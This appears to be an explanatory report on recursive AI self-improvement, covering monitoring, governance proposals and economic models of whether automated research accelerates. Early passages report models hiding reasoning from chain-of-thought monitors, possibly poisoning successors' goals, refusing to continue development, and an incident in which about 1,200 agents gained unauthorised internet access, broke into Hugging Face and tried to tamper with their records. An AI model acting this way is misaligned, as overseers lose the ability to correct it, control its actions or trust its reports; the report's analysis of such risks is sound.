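Values could also affect how long each generation takes, because a laboratory may want to check a model before letting it build the next one. Pachocki expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much confidence developers have in their monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. The company tries not to train the model on how this reasoning looks, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. But Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating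 their reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning out.

Suppose one generation takes six months of research and training, followed by two months of safety testing. If AI makes the research and training ten times faster but testing still takes two months, the total falls from 8 months to 2.6, so the loop runs about three times as fast rather than ten. A laboratory could recover some of the lost speed by automating the tests, or by doing fewer of them, which might be tempting if a competitor was close behind.

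A model might also refuse to help. Anthropic raises the possibility that models would be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't solve the alignment problem. Their developers would still have to accept that decision, and could instead retrain a model that refused openly or give its work to another model. A refusal would therefore probably only cause a delay, unless every sufficiently capable model also refused.

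Secret interference would be harder to deal with. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, and Anthropic worries that rare faults in today's models could compound from one generation to the next. Such interference needn't slow the loop, because a model trying to pass on its own goals would have reason to make its successor work well. Progress might look normal while the goals changed.

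Chan and colleagues also describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident shows that a laboratory can't assume its models will stay within their assigned tasks or leave an honest record. It isn't evidence that models would sabotage AI research, because the agents were working on security tests and not training a successor.

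An AI's values would probably matter more as people did less of the work. While researchers choose the experiments and judge the results, a model has limited influence over its successor. If people only approve the AI's proposals, their control could become a formality. Conitzer points out that experienced judges may be reluctant to overrule a fairly simple program that labels a defendant "high-risk". People would find it even harder to reject a superhuman AI's advice about an even more capable AI.

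### Proposals to pace or ban the loop

Governments could intervene before then, but they would first need to know how far the loop had progressed. AI companies use their newest systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments require companies to report, for example:

- how much of the research AI systems contribute, and how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising
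- how the company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers
- how staff oversee AI researchers, and any incidents involving them

Governments could also require independent evaluations before a company uses a new system internally, or place auditors inside the company, as the United States does with inspectors at nuclear plants.

To control the loop's speed, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making further development conditional on adequate safety measures, or limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period. They also suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres and to verify international agreements. They acknowledge that slowing progress could delay benefits such as medical cures, and that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours. Pachocki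 and Clark co-wrote the paper, so senior people at two of the companies these measures would constrain support considering them.

In September 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes pausing advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules in place. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

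Reason's critical opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says the Sanders-Casar bill mentions recursive self-improvement (RSI) only once and doesn't define it. But the bill would ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Its sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their account the ban would cover systems already in use. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing.

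In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" and called for a "skinny bill" aimed specifically at RSI. He described this as an important priority for the new Congress and thought it might win Republican support. By early December 2026, the September bill had not become law.

Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a bill that would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The bill, called the Human Control Over AI Act, would also place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory.

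Both approaches need a workable definition of RSI. A ban on any AI that contributes to its own improvement would cover a programmer who uses a model to fix a bug in training code. A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement might take effect only after people had stopped taking part. Conditions for approval are just as hard to settle. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. Its suggestions ranged from reducing cyber vulnerabilities to gaining a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems. He thinks they varied so widely because the participants had different outcomes in mind.

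A national law would also leave foreign developers free to continue. Sacks and others argue that slowing down would let less cautious adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, so a longer slowdown would need those countries to take part.

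## When does the loop speed up, and when does it fade?

Slowing or banning RSI matters most if the loop would otherwise accelerate. Chalmers's series of shrinking gains shows that it might not. A better AI does more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Whether the loop accelerates depends on which effect is stronger.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's ratio divides the effort that goes into improving a system by the system's recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) worked out that if both rise in proportion to the system's intelligence, the increases eventually cancel, and the system gains the same amount of intelligence every year instead of the same percentage.

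In the table, effort always rises in proportion to intelligence, and the first doubling of intelligence takes a year.

| Recalcitrance each time intelligence doubles | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | Infinite after two years |
| Stays the same | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | Exponential |
| Rises by 41% | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | Slower than exponential |
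| Doubles | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | The same amount every year |

If effort rises only in proportion to intelligence, any rise in recalcitrance prevents exponential growth. But effort might rise faster than intelligence. If each doubling of intelligence quadrupled the amount of useful research a system did, recalcitrance could double each time and growth would still be exponential. Finding out which case applies would require measuring both effort and recalcitrance, and Benthall points out that Bostrom gives no units for either.

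Bostrom thought that recalcitrance might be low around the human level. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, his reasons included that a project could buy much more hardware, and that an AI that had learned to read well could quickly absorb the internet. A commenter on the guide replied that developers would probably have used up such easy gains on the way to the human level. That was largely right about reading, since developers trained language models on huge amounts of internet text long before the models could do research.

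Benthall thinks recalcitrance is prohibitively high, at least for the ability to make predictions. He argues that a system can't improve on perfectly accurate calculation or run faster than its hardware allows, so it would soon need better data or more hardware. These limits are real, but he doesn't show how close AI is to them. The 700-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency since 2019 suggests that AI was far from them then.

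### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to get better algorithms or more computing power, and how much more it gains by reinvesting that added ability.

He begins with a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called *k*. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the neutrons multiply.

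In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first artificial reactor to pass this threshold. Its *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The level rose this slowly because the reaction depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the other neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

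At a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction takes nearly 1,160 rounds of splitting to double. The rounds in Fermi's reactor lasted about a tenth of a second on average, but without the delay they would have lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second. So *k* determines whether the reaction grows, but its speed also depends on the length of a round, which corresponds to an AI's generation time.

Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean this as an argument by analogy. Uranium isn't intelligent, and it won't try to push a control rod back out. He uses *k* as a loose label for three scenarios:

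- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Ever more work brings only slightly better results. Suppose that the improvement from any amount of work is its natural logarithm. Then 1,000 units of work yield 6.91 units of improvement, and adding those 6.91 units to the work raises the yield by only 0.1%.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI gradually takes over more of the world's intellectual work, and economic growth speeds up until the world economy doubles in perhaps a month to a year.
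- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with short rounds).** An AI rewrites its software or acquires more hardware, and gains a great deal before it needs to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky defends the explosion scenario, but a fixed *k* does not account for research getting harder. Early discoveries may use up the easy ideas, so *k* could start above 1 and later fall below it.

### The standard model

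The economist Charles Jones published a suitable model of innovation in 1995, and several recent papers apply it to AI. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, algorithmic efficiency, *A*, grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The left-hand side is how fast efficiency is rising. *E* is research labour, which was *L* in the general equation for the loop. For simplicity, this version leaves out compute and data.

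The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a laboratory gains from having more researchers at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only 41% faster, because researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. Ord calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect".

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Ord calls the "fishing-out effect". It is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate:

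growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

Suppose the number of researchers is fixed. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before. If β is 0, ideas get no harder to find, and the same team can keep efficiency growing exponentially.

When β is above 0, research labour has to increase to keep the growth rate steady. If λ and β are both 1, a laboratory needs to double its researchers every time efficiency doubles. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, it needs only 41% more researchers for each doubling. In general, one doubling of research labour can sustain λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is called the returns to research effort, *r*. It applies even when humans do all the research, so people can try to estimate it from historical data.

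### What full automation changes

While people do the research, its growth depends on hiring. If AI does all of it, better algorithms can enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues assume that *E* is then proportional to *A*, so that doubling efficiency also doubles research labour. Replacing *E* with *A* in the formula for the growth rate gives

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^λ / *A*^β = *A*^(λ−β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If λ is greater than β, and *r* is therefore above 1, every improvement makes the next one come faster.

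The assumption is easy to justify when *A* measures how efficiently models run, because halving the compute each AI researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many. But *A* usually refers to training efficiency. More efficient training produces a more capable model, not more copies of it, and Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion. Ord describes a model like this as a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, because the AI could also do research that makes itself more intelligent.

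The table compares three values of *r*. In each case β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| 3rd doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 5th doubling | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Total for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 75 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |
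| Pattern | Fades | Exponential | Accelerates |

When *r* is 0.5, efficiency eventually grows roughly with the square of time. It has no ceiling, but the percentage gained each year shrinks towards zero. Exponential growth requires *r* to be exactly 1, which is unlikely.

Even if *r* is below 1, so that progress can't keep accelerating by itself, a single large increase in the research workforce could still produce an intelligence explosion. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and β is 1, and that efficiency was doubling once a year before automation suddenly made research labour a thousand times larger. Progress would immediately become about 32 times faster. Efficiency would double five times in the next five months, which would have taken five years at the old rate, but growth would be slowing throughout and would return to its old rate after about ten doublings. In practice, automation would probably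 arrive more gradually, and a laboratory might not have enough chips for so many researchers to be useful.

How sharply progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, so *r* alone doesn't determine that either. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, *r* is 1.5, and each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. With λ at 1.5 and β at 1, *r* is also 1.5, but each doubling takes only 71% as long as the last. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 doublings in the first case and about seven in the second.

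We also can't tell from the speed of progress whether *r* is above 1, because more money or chips can speed up progress without changing *r*. A laboratory with plenty of both might double efficiency every two months while *r* was 0.9, and a poorer one might take a year while *r* was 1.1. Burtsev (2026) makes this point in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using a ratio related to Yudkowsky's *k*. He divides the boost that each improvement gives to later research by the rate at which research gets harder, and small gains build on themselves if the result is above 1. In the standard model, with capability measured as the logarithm of *A*, this ratio equals *r*.

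### An example with estimated values

Chan and colleagues averaged estimates for three areas of AI research and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.4. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software alone is reducing the compute needed for training.

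| Doubling | How long it takes | Time since the start | Efficiency compared with the start | Speed of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.6 months | 8 times | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14.1 months | 32 times | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 27 days | 16.1 months | 128 times | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 16 days | 17.3 months | 512 times | 11 times |
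| 20th | 19 hours | 18.9 months | 1 million times | 220 times |

Progress is ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the time they take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

The research keeps getting harder. The workforce doubles with every doubling of efficiency, but each doubling still takes 76% as long as the last, so it requires about 1.5 times as much work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that further improvements can require more work even while progress accelerates in calendar time. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find is therefore compatible with acceleration, because it shows that β is above 0 but not that β is greater than λ.

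A λ of 1.40 is surprising, though, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, whereas if researchers duplicated each other's work, progress would be less than twice as fast. Laboratories were also getting far more chips during the years the estimates cover, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the apparent return to research effort may be due to compute. If λ were 1 and β were still 1.01, *r* would be 0.99, and progress would slow very slightly instead of becoming ten times faster.

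### Why the sum ends at 19 months

If the doublings in the example continued forever, they would not take forever. The total would approach

4.5 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months

Efficiency would double infinitely many times in less than two years. This is called singular growth, and it happens in the standard model whenever *r* stays above 1 after full automation.

The 20th doubling would take 19 hours and the 40th about five minutes, which no real laboratory could achieve. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited. They add that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits.

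Ord compares the infinite result to singularities in physics, which physicists take as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before that point. The model could still be useful until then, and in the example it would need to hold for only 17 months to describe a 500-fold rise in efficiency. But it may become implausible well before it reaches the singularity. The ninth doubling takes 16 days, while a large training run can currently take three months or more, so the laboratory would need to make most of its gains without training a new model from scratch.

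The infinity also depends on assuming that the growth rate follows a power of *A*. If the second doubling instead took half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on, every doubling would be faster than the last, but the total time would have no limit. Ord shows that d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A* produces roughly this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. He also argues that singular growth is harder to achieve than the standard equation implies when improvements arrive in separate generations.

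### When people still do some of the research

People and AI now both contribute to research. Cunningham and colleagues have a condition that covers this stage as well as full automation. It uses elasticities, the percentage changes in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input.

*Superintelligence 6* gives an example of a very weak feedback loop. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. They save 0.05% of their time, so they can make the next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. The elasticity of Google's productivity with respect to search speed is only about 0.005.

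The simplest model of AI progress has two loops. The direct loop is the effect of existing algorithms on how easily researchers find new ones. In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up the discovery of improvements by 0.3%, the core loop has a strength of 0.6.

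There is self-sustaining acceleration if

strength of direct loop + strength of core loop > 1

The total must exceed 1 because efficiency has gone up. When *A* is 1% higher, improvements must come more than 1% faster for the percentage growth rate to rise.

In the standard model, the strength of the direct loop is 1 − β, which is −0.01 with the values from the previous example. After full automation the core loop has a strength of 1.40, so the total is 1.39, which is above 1 because λ is greater than β. The core loop is weaker while people still do part of the work. The table shows how much weaker, assuming the number of people and chips stays fixed and AI labour rises in proportion to *A*.

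| Increase in total research labour from 1% more AI labour | Core loop | Total | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 158% |
| 0.50% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 124% |
| 0.72% | 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.90% | 1.26 | 1.25 | 84% |
| 1.00% | 1.40 | 1.39 | 76% |

With these values, acceleration could become self-sustaining before AI did all the research. But the left-hand column isn't the share of tasks that AI performs. An AI could write 90% of a laboratory's code and still have little effect at the margin if the laboratory mainly lacked good judgement about which experiments to run. In a rough calculation for 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the total is still below 1, though rising.

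Even a total above 1 might speed progress up only slightly. If it stayed at 1.05, each doubling of efficiency would take 97% as long as the last, and efficiency would have to increase a millionfold before the doubling time halved. Burtsev similarly warns that a laboratory that has barely passed the threshold could look much like one speeding up for ordinary reasons.

### Loops through money and other laboratories

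More capable AI can also earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. The definition of a software intelligence explosion excludes these economic loops, but they could add to one. They are slower, since chip factories and data centres take years to build. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to singular growth within six years.

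When algorithms, chips and data all accumulate and affect each other, economists put the elasticities in a matrix and check whether its largest eigenvalue is above 1, because adding up the loops is no longer enough. Roughly speaking, this eigenvalue is the factor by which the system multiplies a small gain on each trip around the loops.

Burtsev applies the same idea to laboratories that learn from each other. Suppose each unit of improvement at one laboratory leads to another 0.8 units there and, through published research or staff who change jobs, 0.3 units at a rival, and the same holds for the rival's improvements. In isolation, each laboratory's gains would fade to 11% of their original size after ten rounds. The two laboratories' combined gains, however, would grow by 10% per round, reaching 2.6 times their original size after ten. Someone measuring only one laboratory could therefore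 miss an acceleration across the industry.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The core loop requires AI to get better at AI research, but not at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. Their condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate doesn't include broad capabilities. An AI might get rapidly better at optimising training code without becoming much better at running a business or treating patients.

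Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms. Suppose the loops have a total strength of 1.39, so every doubling of efficiency makes algorithmic progress 1.31 times as fast. Suppose also that each percentage gain in efficiency improves broad capabilities only 71% as much as it did one doubling earlier, perhaps because they require data that is hard to collect. Multiplying 1.31 by 0.71 gives 0.93, so progress in broad capabilities slows by 7% with each doubling while algorithmic progress accelerates.

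Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the division is too clean. They expect a narrow acceleration to include other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and it could eventually spread further. An AI trying only to improve benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

### Growth spurts

AI research involves different kinds of tasks, and AI will probably be better at some than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows as the loop weakens.

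Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. The first time AI doubles that process's efficiency, the total falls from 100 units to 75. The next doubling brings it to 62.5, and the next to about 56. However good the AI gets, the total can't fall below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. At the start, a 1% improvement in the process raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. After four doublings, the same improvement raises it by only about 0.06%, so any loop that depends on improving that process is correspondingly weaker.

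A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its best possible performance. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip uses 50% of the chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing models run faster, and less in designing new network architectures, where a proper test takes a lot of resources. If so, an early acceleration might come mainly from the kinds of improvement that run out soonest. Progress could speed up again if AI then became good at the work holding it back.

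## What do measurements of AI research show about the returns?

With an *r* of 1.4, full automation could make AI progress ten times faster within a year and a half. With an *r* of 0.5, progress would fade. To estimate *r*, economists compare how fast research effort has grown with how fast its results have improved. When both grow at steady rates,

*r* = growth rate of results / growth rate of research effort

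A field that doubles its researchers every two years and its efficiency every year therefore has an *r* of 2.

### Chips and the wider economy

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made this comparison for a wide range of industries, products and firms. They found that research effort was rising substantially while progress per researcher was falling sharply.

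Their best-known example is Moore's law, which took eighteen times as many researchers to sustain in 2014 as in 1971. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times and research effort doubled about 4.2 times:

*r* ≈ 21.5 / 4.2 ≈ 5

Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, yet *r* was far above 1. Even so, chip design might not have taken off if machines had replaced the designers. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Adding only labour would bring a lower return.

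*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calculates *r* for the American economy as a whole from total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 0.27. This differs almost twentyfold from the value for chips, so it would be unwise to apply another field's value to AI.

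### When the simple ratio misleads

Erdil and colleagues recommend the ratio only for rough estimates, because it can be badly wrong when growth isn't steady. For example, if a research team never grows but still makes some progress, the formula divides by zero and *r* comes out infinite, even if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

Erdil and colleagues found a less extreme case in computer chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests per day. To measure results, they converted 255 measurements of playing strength into savings in computing power. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple ratio is about 2.4.

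They then fitted the standard model to the whole record, allowing for random fluctuations and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. This gave an *r* of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple ratio was three times as high, which put it above 1.

Even a long record may contain little information. Erdil and colleagues had 67 yearly measurements for the American economy, but the number of researchers and the level of productivity rose almost in step, so the measurements were worth only about three independent ones for separating λ from β. The data couldn't even rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Most people would find that hard to believe, but their reasons have to come from outside this data.

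### Estimates for AI software

The records for AI are much sparser. For each of the four other kinds of software they examined, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in the field.

With so little data, they used a Bayesian method. They began with a very wide range of possible values for *r*, centred on 1, and gave more weight to values that fitted the growth they observed.

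| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Simple ratio | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

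A reinforcement learning system learns from rewards, and efficiency here means needing fewer attempts. SAT solvers work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best way to use limited resources.

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and SAT solvers have little in common with language models. The efficiency figure for SAT solvers is also very rough, because Erdil and colleagues inferred it from Moore's law and a statement in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

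Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built on these results in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered computer vision the most relevant of the fields and then made several adjustments:

- Laboratories also improve models after the main training run and find ways to run them faster. These gains multiply the gains in training efficiency, and could raise *r* by up to a factor of two.
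- Efficiency figures don't fully capture new abilities, which could plausibly double *r* again.
- Past progress took place while computing power was growing, so *r* would be lower with a fixed number of chips.

After the first two adjustments, their best guess for *r* was roughly 1 to 4, and the third lowered it to roughly 0.5 to 2. As a cross-check, they compared the typical rate of improvement in algorithms in general, 28% a year, with the growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. The ratio gives an *r* of 4, though they advise taking it with "an especially large grain of salt".

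Each of these adjustments is big enough to determine whether *r* is above 1, and each depends largely on judgement. The final range is a reasonable summary of what two informed people thought in early 2025, but it is less of a measurement than the computer vision figure it started from.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) extended the Bayesian method to language models. They say they measured effort by the number of papers, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9.

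The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Chan and colleagues still used these estimates in September 2026 to calculate how quickly AI progress might accelerate.

### A less favourable estimate from OpenAI

Ho and Whitfill also tried a more direct measure of research effort, using data on OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and compute about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models tripled. These are continuous growth rates of 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1 per year.

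To combine staff and compute, Ho and Whitfill weighted each by its share of research spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes the compute share 59%. With adjustments for things like shares given to staff, it might be 75%. They settled on about two-thirds:

growth of research effort ≈ (0.67 × 1.3) + (0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 1.15

*r* ≈ 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

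This estimate is only slightly below 1, but research effort here includes compute, which would stay fixed in a software intelligence explosion. If 1% more labour adds a third of 1% to research effort, then *r* for labour alone is a third as large. The OpenAI estimate falls to about 0.3, and the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6.

That calculation assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a lack of compute, at a fixed rate. Nobody has measured this reliably. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from four leading laboratories, and two versions of its model gave conflicting answers.

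### How close are today's laboratories?

These estimates of *r* concern what would happen after full automation. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI was already contributing enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. They wrote the condition for this as a product of three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability > 1

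They then estimated what they could:

1. **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency had tripled every year. Staff and computing power had also roughly tripled, so the ratio was about 1.
2. **Effect of efficiency on capability.** They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many different tests on one scale. Doubling a model's training compute has typically added about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. In their units, this is an elasticity of 6.5.
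3. **Effect of capability on research effort.** They had almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculated how large it would need to be: 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

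Doubling efficiency raises capability by 4.5 points. If each point increases research effort by about 15%, those 4.5 points roughly double it, which is the threshold for keeping progress steady when the return to research is 1.

For a rough idea of the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues went back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineering work at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

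4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9% per point. At this rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by just under half. To average 15% per point, the speed-up would have had to be about ninefold.

Even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold speed-up is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. The speed-up also applies only to human tasks, which are only part of research, so research as a whole would speed up by less. If the true speed-up were twofold, the gain would be about 4% per point.

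### Why the figure should rise

Cunningham and colleagues expect each point of capability to add more to research productivity than it did in the past. They note that research productivity rose much more between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-1 and GPT-2. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. Suppose the first 12 points doubled the speed of research and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues couldn't distinguish this from a steady 9% with the figures they had.

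Some other evidence suggests that the returns to AI agents' research diminish quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much agents could speed up the training of a small language model as they spent more money on the task. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but in the run that METR analysed, their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. METR estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and the returns to spending on it fell much more slowly. If this is typical, giving today's agents more computing time would add little to research, although better agents might keep finding improvements for longer.

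### How the threshold depends on the rate of progress

The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and Cunningham and colleagues list several conflicting estimates. The table shows the threshold for each estimate if their other figures stay the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
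|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training (the figure they used) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.10 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). If it is right, the threshold is about 7%, and the reported fourfold speed-up would already pass it. Epoch AI also suggests that most software progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues leave laboratories' large spending on data out of their measure of research effort. Including it could change the return to research again, in either direction, depending on how fast that spending has grown.

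So their conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining is less secure than the comparison of 9% with 15% suggests. They describe the calculation as very rough.

### Software gains that depend on scale

The first two rows of the table come from a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms had improved much faster for large models than for small ones. One reason is that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saves a lot of compute in large training runs but relatively little in small ones.

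This makes the past a less reliable guide to a software intelligence explosion. Laboratories may have benefited from new algorithms partly because they kept training larger models. If they stopped adding chips, they might find that further algorithmic progress did less for them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model, in which capability depends on algorithmic efficiency, *A*, and training compute, *T*:

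capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here min(*A*, *T*) means the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* is fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect. A researcher who had data only from a period when *T* was growing and stayed above *A* would never see this limit.

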